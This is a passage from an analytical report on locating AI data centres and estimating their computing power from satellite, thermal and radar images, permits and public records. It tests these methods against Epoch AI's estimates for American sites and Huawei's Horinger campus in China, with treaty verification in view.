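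That workload would overwhelm a group like Epoch. A large intelligence service could manage it once, if it thought the result worth 24 person-years, and could reduce the work by checking the most suspicious buildings first. Google's *Introduction to the Satellite Embedding Dataset* describes a model that summarises satellite observations of each place as 64 numbers, so a user can pick a known data centre and look for places with similar numbers. Ranking candidates by this similarity might help, although many of the top results might still be warehouses.

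Heat is another possible filter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, since the chips in data centres run constantly. In March 2026 the company SatVu launched a satellite that maps heat at up to 3.5 metres per pixel. The FAS expects useful details of data centres to be visible at that resolution but leaves testing this to future research.

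Detectors like these would miss some data centres that don't look typical. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Meta's Prometheus is partly in weatherproof tents and partly in rented space. If the training images came mostly from American campuses, the detector could also miss foreign designs, such as those with indoor substations. Such errors are worse than random ones because they could leave out all of a company's or country's sites.

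### How lists go wrong

Lists of sites go out of date. An old image can show a field where there is now a data centre, and an old database entry can describe a building that has since changed. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) matched addresses to building outlines from a March 2024 map and found that some records were out of date. It also warns that companies build so fast that some facilities may not appear in the available images. Outdated records usually show up as disagreements between sources, such as a permit for a building that the image does not show.

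A recent satellite image does not always show whether a data centre is finished. SynMax had marked two 30 MW Microsoft units in Ashburn, Virginia, as completed until it flew a drone over them in December 2025 and found builders still at work. Lists that are accurate when published also need frequent revision. Epoch's figure for Colossus 2 rose from 946 MW to 1,246 MW between two editions in late 2026.

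A list can count the same site more than once if it appears under different names. The Abilene campus can appear under OpenAI, which uses it, Oracle, which owns the chips, or Crusoe, which developed it, so a careless compiler could count it three times. Several entries with the same location or suspiciously similar capacities are a sign of duplication. Comparing coordinates catches most duplicates, but entries for the same campus can be hundreds of metres apart because an address may point to a different building. Merging all nearby entries would wrongly combine separate sites, such as those of Meta, Amazon and Microsoft in New Albany.

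Compilers also count different things. SynMax's 886 campuses contain more than five times as many units, whereas Epoch counts a campus as one data centre, even if its buildings are up to about 10 km apart. Two lists of the same buildings could therefore differ fivefold in length.

Some announced projects are never built. According to SynMax, companies obtain permits for projects they never start, and a compiler who relies on press releases will add all of them. These entries are fairly easy to detect, since free images taken after the promised opening date will show bare ground. It is harder to tell a cancelled project from a late one. In SynMax's test, analysts considered the official opening dates of 12 projects physically impossible, and 11 of those projects opened late or had still not opened. Epoch AI avoids most of this problem by waiting until construction starts, but it must still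 judge later phases. In its *Huawei Horinger* entry, Epoch mentions a report that the campus could grow to 50 buildings and treats that phase as unconfirmed.

Small sites that nobody reports are the hardest to notice, because they cause no disagreement between sources. A company can install a few hundred servers in an existing building without clearing land or attracting press coverage. If it rents space that already has enough power and cooling, it may not need a new permit. SynMax does not monitor listed units that it cannot see in satellite images, and it cannot ask for images of a site that is not on any list. Analysts may learn that such sites exist only when the chips sold to a country far outnumber those at the sites they have found, and they still will not know where the missing sites are.

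## Confirming a site and estimating its computing power

After finding a candidate site, analysts must confirm its purpose and estimate its computing power. Satellite images cannot show the chips under a roof, so most of the evidence has to come from the equipment outside.

### Telling an AI data centre from other buildings

A data hall, a warehouse and a factory can all look like a large box with a flat, pale roof, but they usually differ in what is along their walls. The Federation of American Scientists considers a building likely to be a warehouse if an image shows only trucks and loading bays there. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together, because a factory could easily have one of these but is less likely to have all three.

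Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top. Cooling towers, which release heat from water into the air, have a few fans several feet across. Air-cooled chillers have many small fans in a grid. Backup generators are also boxes, arranged in rows beside the hall, but they have no fans and may have exhaust stacks. An outdoor substation is a grey slab with steel frames, cables and transformers. A switchyard looks similar but generally has no transformers, because it reroutes power without changing the voltage. Some sites have gas turbines, which are larger than the backup generators and have round exhaust stacks.

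These signs are not always visible. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, and in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates the substation may be indoors too. A substation next to a data hall may also supply a different facility. An analyst who sees only a pale building and an enclosed substation has fairly weak evidence.

Older satellite images can help because they may show more of a building before the roof covered it. According to the FAS, builders clear the site, mark out the halls, lay foundations and put up a steel frame before they add the roof and walls. Images from the foundation stage may show where the rows of racks will stand, which gives a rough idea of capacity. An analyst who discovers the building years later can still search archives for such an image, although a satellite may not have taken one at the right time.

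Telling an AI data centre from an ordinary one is harder, because both have cooling units, generators and a substation. The main physical difference is how much power the equipment uses in a given space. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a modern rack of Nvidia chips draws over 100 kW, while racks in other data centres commonly draw about 10 kW. An AI data centre should therefore need more cooling for its size. As a baseline, the 403 large American data centres in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* had an average capacity of 39.9 MW and about 1,600 watts per square metre of floor. A site with several times that much power per square metre probably runs AI chips.

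A low power density does not rule out AI chips, however. Khazna advertised its 100 MW Ajman data centre as designed for AI, but the site's footprint is 100,000 square metres, which gives only 1,000 watts per square metre. AI chips may also occupy part of a site that serves other customers. Epoch AI's *xAI QTS Atlanta* describes a cluster of 12,448 AI chips that draws only 17 MW, at a site run by QTS, which rents out data centre space. Epoch needed company disclosures and regulatory filings as well as images to describe the cluster.

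Epoch made the same kind of mistake at a much larger site, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, where its estimate originally included five ordinary data centres and a tent that did not house AI chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that an industry expert pointed this out in April 2026, and that Epoch then cut its estimate of the site's final computing power from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e. Epoch knew the project's owner, location and purpose, but could not tell from outside which buildings were for AI.

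Cryptocurrency mines cause similar confusion, because they also run specialised chips around the clock and need a lot of power. Their hardware and cooling differ from a data centre's, but nobody seems to have published a tested rule for recognising a mine from above. SatVu's (2025) thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, shows heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, all of which an AI data centre could also have. The easiest way to identify a mine may be to find out who owns the site.

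### The FAS study of satellite images

The FAS study tested these visual signs on two known sites. Its author, who had also annotated images for Epoch, used Ajman to see how well satellites can follow construction, and xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis to try to identify the parts of a working data centre.

At Ajman, the images were a useful check on the developer's schedule. Khazna said in October 2024 that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in November 2025 builders were still working on the roof. By then the company had changed its target for the first phase to December 2026, which the study considers much more realistic.

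At Colossus 1, the author identified the main hall, three substations, gas turbines, backup generators and two types of cooling equipment. The local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one of the substations. Another substation was about the same size, so the author inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This agreed with an announcement the utility had made in May 2025. However, the estimate relied on having a substation of known capacity at the same site for comparison.

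Counting equipment was easier. xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. A satellite image from October showed 12. The study concludes that satellite images are good for monitoring construction and visible equipment and can support broad estimates of capacity, though it accepts that the chips can't be seen. This partly answers the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that such images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use.

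The study is less informative about how often an analyst would misidentify a building. The author knew in advance that both sites were data centres and did not try to pick them out from unlabelled warehouses and factories. The study also focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. A fair test for treaty purposes would include smaller sites and give the analyst no advance information about which buildings are data centres.

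### From cooling units to chips

Epoch usually starts its capacity estimates with the cooling equipment. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher there, told 404 Media that the team often has little other information about power. The method works because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the cooling equipment must remove. Epoch AI gets from the cooling units to computing power in four steps:

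1. Cooling capacity = capacity per unit × number of units
2. IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead
3. Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)
4. H100e = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Epoch estimates each unit's capacity with a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model's inputs are the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it occupies. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server, such as its memory and ordinary processors. The IT overhead, which Epoch sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. The last step uses the H100's maximum number of 8-bit operations per second.

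The first group of chips at Colossus 2, for example, had about 110,000 Nvidia GB200s. Their servers drew about 210 MW, or 1.9 kW per chip, and multiplying by 1.14 gives 239 MW of IT power. Each chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the group had 278,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

The largest errors in estimating cooling capacity come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch's analysts got 1.5 GW when they applied their model of cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, which uses air-cooled condensers. They noticed the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might not have noticed an error of 50 per cent.

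Even when the type of cooling equipment is identified correctly, the true cooling capacity can be as little as half or as much as twice Epoch's estimate. It depends on how the operator runs the equipment, including how fast the fans turn, which an image does not show. Epoch says it has not seen errors this large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly exact. One was a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers, each with two fans. Epoch's model gave 210.5 MW, and the water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 MW.

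Where Epoch had another reference figure, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, its model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. But Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so errors at new sites could well be larger, especially in countries that use different cooling equipment.

Converting cooling capacity to IT power adds a smaller error. The cooling overhead must be between 1 and the ratio of the site's total power to its IT power. Epoch normally assumes a ratio of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. If those assumptions are right, a poor choice of cooling overhead can change the result by at most 20 or 40 per cent respectively.

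Other evidence can narrow the range. Epoch has six estimates of total power per building at the Abilene campus, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and considers 147 MW the most trustworthy. Permits for backup generators also help, since companies often install enough to run the whole site. But the permits are becoming a less reliable guide at the largest AI data centres, some of which have much less backup power than they need at their peak.

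The number and type of chips are harder to establish. Unless the owner discloses them, Epoch looks at which chips the company was buying and assumes that they started running about three months later. Epoch then converts the chips to H100e using the maximum speed on the manufacturer's data sheet, so two sites with the same H100e may perform differently on real work, particularly if one has a slower network between the chips.

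### The Google Omaha example

Google's data centre in Omaha shows how much computing power per megawatt depends on the type of chip. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the site had 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100e in September 2026, or about 840 H100e per megawatt. Epoch projects that it will have 395 MW and 904,000 H100e in 2028, or about 2,290 per megawatt. Computing power would grow about 4.5-fold, while IT power would rise by only two thirds.

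The increase is even clearer building by building. Epoch estimates that each of the five buildings has or will have 79 MW of IT power.

| Building | Start of operation | H100e added | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 5,080 |

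Buildings 4 and 5 are forecasts, and construction had not started on either in May 2026. Even among the three existing buildings, the newest has nearly three times the computing power of the oldest for the same electricity. These figures depend on Epoch's assumptions about which of Google's chips are in each building. They also don't follow directly from the cooling towers, because 79 MW is far below what 210 MW of cooling would normally suggest. Google may have installed a lot of spare capacity, or Epoch may have relied on other evidence.

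An analyst who knew only that a building had 79 MW of IT power could therefore be wrong about its computing power by a factor of almost three today, and perhaps ten by 2028. To make a better estimate, the analyst also needs to know the generation of the chips. The construction date is a useful clue, but owners can replace old chips. If Google put its latest chips into Building 1, the building might look the same from above.

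Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* reports that in November 2026 Epoch revised its estimates for Huawei's data centre at Wuhu, China. The estimate of computing power fell by 45 per cent, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while the estimate of electrical power hardly changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch made the revision because it now thinks the site has far fewer of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips than it had assumed, and also has 83,600 Nvidia H20s, a reduced-performance chip designed for the Chinese market.

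This uncertainty matters most near a treaty's minimum size. If the minimum were 10,000 H100e, a data centre would need about 20 MW to reach it with chips like those in Omaha's first building, but only 7 MW with those in the third and 2 MW with those Epoch expects in the fifth. As companies bought newer chips, an intelligence service that searched only for sites above 20 MW would miss more and more of the sites the treaty covered.

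### Estimates checked against disclosed figures

The Colossus 2 data centre provides some of the best checks on estimates based on cooling equipment, because its owner later published figures for investors. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* says that 121 air-cooled chillers were in place in September 2025, enough to support about 200 MW. In the filing for its stock market listing, SpaceX gave a figure of about 210 MW for the first group of chips. Epoch takes this to mean the AI servers alone, which implies 239 MW of IT power, so the estimate from the chillers was about 16 per cent too low. The estimate from cooling equipment for June 2026 was about 850 MW, about 10 per cent below Epoch's final estimate of 946 MW, which draws on the filing.

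The cooling count also helped to show that Elon Musk was exaggerating when he claimed in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. Epoch calculated that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch's later timeline, which takes account of the filing, has only the first group of chips running at that time. Cooling counts are particularly good for disproving inflated claims because a company cannot run many more chips than it can cool, although it can install more cooling than it uses.

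At Colossus 1 the range was much wider. Epoch's calculations gave about 200 to 500 MW, according to the FAS study, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The site has since changed, and figures for it can also measure different things. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, estimates the site's total power supply, from gas turbines and the grid, at about 500 MW. Epoch's figure of 340 MW covers only IT power. Multiplying it by 1.4 to estimate total power gives 476 MW, close to Cleanview's figure. An analyst who overlooked the difference between IT power and total power might think one of the two estimates was seriously wrong.

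Together, these checks suggest that a careful analyst can usually estimate the power of a large American site to within a few tens of per cent. They are weaker evidence about sites in other countries. Epoch can check its estimates only where a company or public authority discloses information, and those are also the sites where it has the most evidence to work from.

Epoch's largest error at Abilene was about timing. It had estimated that the campus would reach 600 MW on 1 April 2026. On 22 April a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was running, or about 300 MW including cooling and other overheads. If Epoch's 600 MW also included overheads, as its estimate of 147 MW per building suggests, the estimate was about twice the true figure. Epoch moved the date to late May. The buildings existed, and Epoch may have been right about their eventual capacity, but not all of them were running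 yet.

### Telling a running site from an idle one

Ordinary satellite images are poor evidence of whether a finished data centre is in use. Any cars outside show only that staff are probably there. Epoch therefore has to make assumptions. It marked the first building at Omaha as operational six months after the roof was complete, when the equipment outside had looked finished for five months. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) describes four buildings that had roofs and looked structurally complete, but Epoch could not confirm that any of them was running.

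Thermal infrared cameras can detect the heat from working equipment. The clearest published examples come from drones. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* describes a drone flight over Abilene in late 2025. All the heat exchangers beside the first two buildings were hot, which SynMax took as proof that the chips were running. This confirmed the developer's earlier announcement that the buildings were operational. SynMax also calls the heat definitive evidence of AI work, but ordinary computing would heat the equipment too.

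SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* reports a more informative second test, at a campus in Red Oak, Texas, with several 52 MW units. A commercial database listed one unit as under construction and due to open at the end of February 2026, but thermal images from January showed that it was already running. Two other units looked complete but were not yet operating. Ordinary images would have shown all three as finished buildings.

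SynMax charges $1,000 for such a visit, so cost is not a problem in the United States. But a foreign government is unlikely to get permission to fly drones over Chinese data centres before a treaty is signed. It would have to rely on satellites, for which the public evidence is much weaker.

Free thermal images are very coarse. HAQAST (2025), a NASA-supported research team, used images of this kind from the Landsat 8 satellite to study the heat load of data centres. A building can look warm in these images even when it is not running, because the sun also heats large roofs. Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues (2026) claim in *The data heat island effect* that land surface temperatures rise by an average of 2°C after AI data centres start operating. The blogger Andy Masley has attacked the paper as exceptionally poor research. Replacing fields with roofs and tarmac would warm the surface even if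 the chips were never switched on, so this average rise is weak evidence about any particular building.

Commercial satellites offer much more detail. SatVu's image of the Rockdale bitcoin mine has 3.5-metre pixels, and the company says it shows which parts of the site are active. SatVu describes the image as near real time, but Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that it came from an earlier satellite, HotSat-1, whose camera later failed. According to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, that satellite stopped operating in December 2023, two years before SatVu released the image. SatVu did not publish operating records that would let outsiders check its claim about which parts were active.

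SatVu now has a working replacement satellite, HotSat-2. UP42's *SatVu*, a page for buyers of satellite data, offers its images and includes a sample of a data centre in Abilene. In SatVu's *Hot or Not* (2026), analysts combined the company's thermal images with other data to conclude that a unit at a gas export terminal in Texas was running. This makes it plausible that the method would also work for a large data centre, although a gas plant is a different kind of target.

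Thermal satellites are better suited to checking known sites than to searching for new ones. According to SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), each image covers 16 square kilometres, so covering China once would take about 600,000 images. Clouds block infrared as well as visible light. Heat in a single image could come from equipment tests before a site opens, and a fully equipped site may be running at only part of its capacity. Epoch AI estimates that average power use is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity. Repeated images would help with both problems, but they would not identify the chips or show whether the chips were training an AI model.

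Radar satellites can follow construction at night and through cloud. Umbra, a radar satellite company, offers images with a resolution of up to 16 centimetres, sharp enough in principle to show cooling units and other equipment. Huang, Osmanoglu and colleagues say in *Commercial Synthetic Aperture Radar Data for Surface Deformation and Change* that commercial radar satellites can image any place in the world within an hour. The Space Review's *Seeing through the storm* shows a radar image of Intel's building site in Ohio alongside an ordinary image partly hidden by cloud. However, radar mainly records shapes and surfaces, and a data centre has much the same shape whether it is running or idle.

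No one seems to have published a test of radar on a data centre, or measured how accurately thermal satellites can tell running data centres from idle ones. A thermal test would not be difficult. Researchers could buy thermal images of several American campuses, ask analysts to label each building as running or idle, and compare the labels with operators' records.

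## Trying it in China

Most checks of these methods have used American sites. China publishes different records, and many of its data centres use different chips. The best public test of the methods in China is Epoch AI's study of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, about 400 km from Beijing.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Chinese officials had announced this site, so nobody needed to search the whole country for it. China Daily (2023), a state newspaper, reported the groundbreaking ceremony on 8 October 2023. It named the district, Horinger New Area, and said the project would cover 398 hectares and hold more than a million servers.

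*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) condenses a longer study that Epoch AI published on 6 November 2026. It divides the Horinger campus into west, south and north zones. Satellite images show that builders demolished villages to make room for them. Huawei's documents describe servers designed mainly for training and running large AI models. Only the west and south zones have enough cooling equipment for AI chips, so Epoch leaves the north zone out of its estimate.

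Epoch AI used several signs to decide when each building started running. Satellites record the colours in an image at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears. Epoch found these smears on the cooling towers of three buildings. It also looked for water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside. For a fourth building, it relied on a local government notice about a completion filing in September 2026 and added three months for installing servers.

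| Building | Start of operation | IT power added | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 | May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 | August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | December 2026 (estimated) | 46 MW | 23,000 |
| 6 | February 2028 (estimated) | 135 MW | 37,000 |

The first three buildings have 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e. Buildings 1 and 4 both looked nearly complete in February 2025, but Building 4 still lacked some cooling towers and started operating about eleven months later than Building 1. An analyst who assumed they would open together would have counted Building 4 almost a year early.

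Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish article about the study, reports that Epoch used the cooling units to estimate a combined capacity of 286 MW for the four buildings due to be running by the end of 2026. Epoch compared this with the capacities of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). The figures agree fairly well, but the substation must power the cooling as well as the computing equipment. With Epoch's usual allowance for overheads, 286 MW of computing equipment would need well over 300 MW in total.

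Empty racks could explain the difference. Epoch assumes only 76 per cent of the racks are in use, which lowers 286 MW to about 217 MW. However, the 76 per cent is a reported average for all of Horinger New Area, and Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier. If all the racks in the three running buildings were in use, the campus would have about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000. If half were in use, it would have about 53,000.

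Epoch estimates from Huawei's chip sales that the campus has 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equal to about three quarters of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B. The resulting estimate of computing power could change as much as the estimate for Huawei's Wuhu campus, which Epoch cut by almost half.

Huawei's chips are less efficient, so a data centre that uses them would need more power and cooling equipment, making it easier for a foreign intelligence service to recognise. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. At those rates, a Chinese site with 10,000 H100e of Ascend chips would need about 21 MW, whereas an American site with Colossus 2's chips would need less than 9 MW. Newer Huawei chips may not change this soon, since Epoch projects only about 270 H100e per megawatt for Building 6. But the difference in efficiency doesn't help the intelligence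 service if the site's owner has obtained Nvidia chips.

### Other Chinese sites in Epoch's database

Epoch AI's summary of its 99 sites gives no total for China. The database includes at least three Chinese campuses: Horinger in Inner Mongolia, Wuhu, and a larger one at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), the Ulanqab campus has 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100e, about 50% more than Horinger, and could reach 700 MW in the third quarter of 2027.

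There is less evidence for the Ulanqab estimate. VNET has described the campus as built for large language models, but Epoch can say only that the chips are "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok. Epoch's estimate of power and computing capacity depends on satellite images and assumptions about the chips, and Epoch doesn't list company disclosures among its sources for it. Satellite images still make it possible to follow the construction. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* satellite viewer shows that one building had all its chillers and lacked only a roof, so Epoch expected it to open by the end of 2026.

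Huawei provided leads to other sites in August 2025, when it named its main computing hubs as Gui'an, Ulanqab, "Horqin" and Wuhu, according to Gizmochina (2025). "Horqin" is probably a mistake for Horinger, since Horqin is a different part of Inner Mongolia, hundreds of kilometres to the east. A list of sites that included both names could lead an analyst to search the wrong place.

### Why the counts disagree

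The 2025 report by Strider and SCSP is a source for the claim that China has more than 250 AI data centres, but the figure came from an analyst at a government-affiliated consultancy. The analyst was counting centres that China had finished or started building by mid-2024. Strider's own search found 207, of which 106 were operating and 101 had only been announced. Two of the 207 were outside China, in Indonesia and the Philippines.

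Strider's definition depends heavily on labels. It includes Chinese-owned sites that Chinese sources call "intelligent computing centres" or "supercomputing centres" and describe as used for machine learning or similar work. Some opened as early as 2010, long before the current AI boom. The definition could exclude a building where a cloud company had put thousands of AI chips if the company called it a "cloud data centre".

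Other definitions give very different numbers. Besides the 633 large data centres of all kinds, Hanso gives a 2023 count of 60 intelligent computing centres and 14 national supercomputing centres. Antena 3 CNN's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume* cites Stanford University research that found about ten times as many AI data centres in the United States as in China. If China had about 200 by the same definition, the United States would have about 2,000.

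Strider's list also misses much of the recent construction in the west. Inner Mongolia is not among the ten regions where Strider found the most sites, and the tenth has eight, so Strider had found at most eight sites in Inner Mongolia by March 2025. But officials in Horinger New Area alone now report 62 data centre projects at various stages, according to El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026). Companies are running or planning 89 data centre projects in Ulanqab, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026).

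Growth since early 2025 explains some of the gap. The local counts also include bank data centres and unfinished projects. A "project" may also be smaller than a site. Epoch treats Huawei's three zones at Horinger as one data centre, while local officials could have registered each phase separately. The total for Horinger is also uncertain, since OKDiario's *Bajo tierra, en cuevas, y entrenando también inteligencia artificial* gives 66 projects at the end of June 2026.

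Official figures for computing power don't depend on how a site is defined, but they have other problems. Chinese officials measure computing power in EFLOPS, or billions of billions of operations per second. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the latest national figure, 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, which comes from a Chinese industry conference. The table compares it with other published figures.

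| Date | EFLOPS | What the figure covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 246 | All computing in China, from a government institute | Strider and SCSP |
| 2024 | 725 | AI computing in China, from the market researcher IDC and the server maker Inspur | Strider and SCSP |
| March 2025 | over 750 | AI data centres on Strider's list, running and planned | Strider and SCSP |
| June 2025 | 788 | AI computing in China | Tao |
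| August 2026 | 363 | Inner Mongolia alone | El Español |

The method makes a large difference to the first two figures. IDC and Inspur's estimate for AI alone is almost three times the government institute's total for all computing. One reason is numerical precision. A chip performs more operations per second when it uses less precise numbers, and AI work usually needs only 16 or 8 bits per number, while much ordinary computing uses 32. According to Strider and SCSP, the government's 2025 target of 105 EFLOPS for AI would be about 210 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision. Precision therefore explains a factor of about two, and different estimates of the number of chips may explain the rest.

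The 788 EFLOPS figure uses 16-bit precision. An H100 provides about 0.001 EFLOPS at that precision, so the figure corresponds to roughly 800,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100e, with very wide uncertainty. The two figures would differ even if both were accurate, because ChinaTalk includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries.

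Figures from Horinger suggest that officials are counting 16-bit operations. They report 146 EFLOPS of AI computing for all 62 projects in the New Area. Epoch estimates that Huawei's campus has 160 EFLOPS at 8-bit precision, or about 80 at 16-bit. If officials were counting 8-bit operations, this one campus would exceed the total for the whole area. At 16-bit precision, it would have a little over half the total, which is plausible. The comparison also gives some support to Epoch's estimate, although a large error in either figure could make it invalid.

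Strider could not determine the numerical precision used for each site's capacity, so its total mixes different units. It also counts a data centre as operating once the first phase opens, but gives it the capacity planned for all phases. Even with this planned capacity included, the 94 operating sites with a known capacity average only 3.7 EFLOPS, or about 3,800 H100e at 16-bit precision. Many would fall below a treaty minimum of 10,000 H100e, so a count of 207 sites could overstate how many a treaty would cover. It could also omit some of the biggest sites.

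Figures for electrical power are even less useful for counting AI sites. SemiAnalysis estimates that China has about 24 GW of working data centre capacity, according to Világgazdaság. At Horinger's ratio of computing power to electricity, 24 GW of AI data centres would hold more than 11 million H100e, about four times ChinaTalk's estimate. Most of the 24 GW must therefore serve ordinary computing or be unused.

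### Chinese records in place of American permits

The nearest Chinese equivalents to American permits are environmental approvals, reviews of energy use, and project registrations with local planning offices. State-owned companies also publish tenders for construction work and servers. These documents could reveal a site before builders clear the land, but the work at Horinger and Ulanqab gives little evidence of how often they do. The clearest example of an official record being useful was the completion notice for Building 2, which Epoch was already watching.

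Local government announcements are more common, because officials want to attract investors. The announcements tend to give a project's size and ambitions rather than its exact equipment. State media add details about individual sites. China Daily, for example, reported a capacity of 6,700 petaflops (6.7 EFLOPS) at China Mobile's AI data centre in Horinger New Area. Foreign reporters can still visit some of these places. In Ulanqab, CNN's reporters saw the names of Huawei, VNET and the video company Kuaishou on the buildings, according to Antena 3 CNN.

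Financial records can reveal chips that satellite images would not. Bloomberg examined documents filed with Chinese regulators and found that a company had used a rack of 72 advanced Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre as security for a loan of 96 million yuan, according to UA.News' *Nvidia Blackwell systems installed at Shanghai data center*. The reporters traced the rack's serial number to its Taiwanese manufacturer. The rack had perhaps 180 H100e of computing power, too little to stand out in any image. But such a filing exists only if the owner borrows against the equipment, so this method would not find chips that a company bought with cash.

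China's national plan for data centres helps to narrow the search. Under the "East Data, West Compute" policy, which the government formalised in 2021, companies should build most very large data centres in western regions with plentiful energy. The policy names eight hub areas, four of them in the west: Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia. According to OKDiario, China's National Data Administration said the eight hubs held over 80 per cent of the country's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

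This makes satellite searches much cheaper. OKDiario also reports that Horinger has more than 30 computing buildings within a radius of three kilometres. Detailed images of that area, about 28 square kilometres, would cost about $400 to $8,500 at $15 to $300 per square kilometre. An intelligence service could regularly photograph every known cluster in the eight hubs for much less than one national search would cost. It would still need another way to find the remaining fifth of AI capacity, which may include rented halls in large cities.

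Chinese records have become harder to access from abroad since 2022. In 2023 the academic database CNKI restricted foreign subscribers' access to theses and statistical yearbooks, and the financial data company Wind limited overseas access to some company records. Analysts use such records to connect an obscure project company with its parent. Some official Chinese websites that are public in China also do not open from foreign internet addresses. An intelligence service could get around most of these blocks more easily than a research institute could.

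Online maps are also of limited help. In Zhangjiakou, a data-centre cluster near Beijing, Google's maps have misaligned streets and blurred areas around some data centres. Baidu's maps often place buildings more accurately but give little information about what they are.

Subsidies may also distort the public record. Tao reports electricity subsidies of up to 50 per cent for large data centres that use Chinese chips, and a ban on foreign chips in new projects with government support. Owners therefore have a reason to advertise Huawei chips and keep quiet about Nvidia ones. A list based on announcements could be most complete for the sites with the least computing power per megawatt.

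### Unfinished and idle data centres

Many announced projects have not become working AI data centres. Tom's Hardware reports that low local demand left much of the hardware in server farms in western China unused after a building programme began in 2022. Tech Edition's *China builds rival to US Project Stargate* instead attributes this to local governments diverting resources to places with more demand. Both describe a plan to connect the underused sites and sell their spare capacity.

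The evidence on current demand is more mixed. The 76 per cent rack occupancy at Horinger suggests only moderate spare capacity. According to Világgazdaság, oversupply did not seem a serious danger in October 2026, because AI use and chip rental prices were rising. Idle sites from the earlier programme may therefore be filling up. Neither source gives a national count of unused sites.

A baseline list should treat idle sites differently from sites that do not exist. If companies never built a third of the 101 announced sites on Strider's list, about a sixth of the whole list would be false positives. Analysts could cheaply remove most of these by checking recent satellite images. But a finished building full of unused chips belongs on the list, since its owner could switch them on at any time. An empty hall is a borderline case. It has no computing power today, but Epoch allows three months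 for installing servers, which is less time than many treaty negotiations would take.

Announced capacities need as much checking as announced sites. Huawei's Horinger project was supposed to have more than a million servers. Three years later it had about 113,000 chips, roughly a ninth of the plan even if each server held only one chip. A list should also separate plans from equipment. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek wants to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a planned data centre in Inner Mongolia, but the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

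Building times also affect how quickly a list goes out of date. Chinese data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States, according to Világgazdaság. Huawei's buildings at Horinger have taken longer, about two years from the start of the outer shell to nearly full operation. A service should therefore expect large differences between sites and update its list more than once a year.

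### Military and government sites

Good public evidence on military data centres in China is scarce. Strider and SCSP checked 856 owners, operators, suppliers and parent companies connected with the sites on their list, and found that 88 had at least one tie to the armed forces, the defence industry or organisations under American restrictions. The count covers organisations rather than data centres, and a tie could be as slight as being a registered supplier, so it does not show how many of the data centres do military work.

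One site on the list, the Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, does advertise such work, offering services for drone development and military databases. Two state-owned companies set it up with Huawei. It is also a general-purpose AI centre with a public address. Strider included only publicly announced sites, so its list cannot show how many unannounced data centres the armed forces run.

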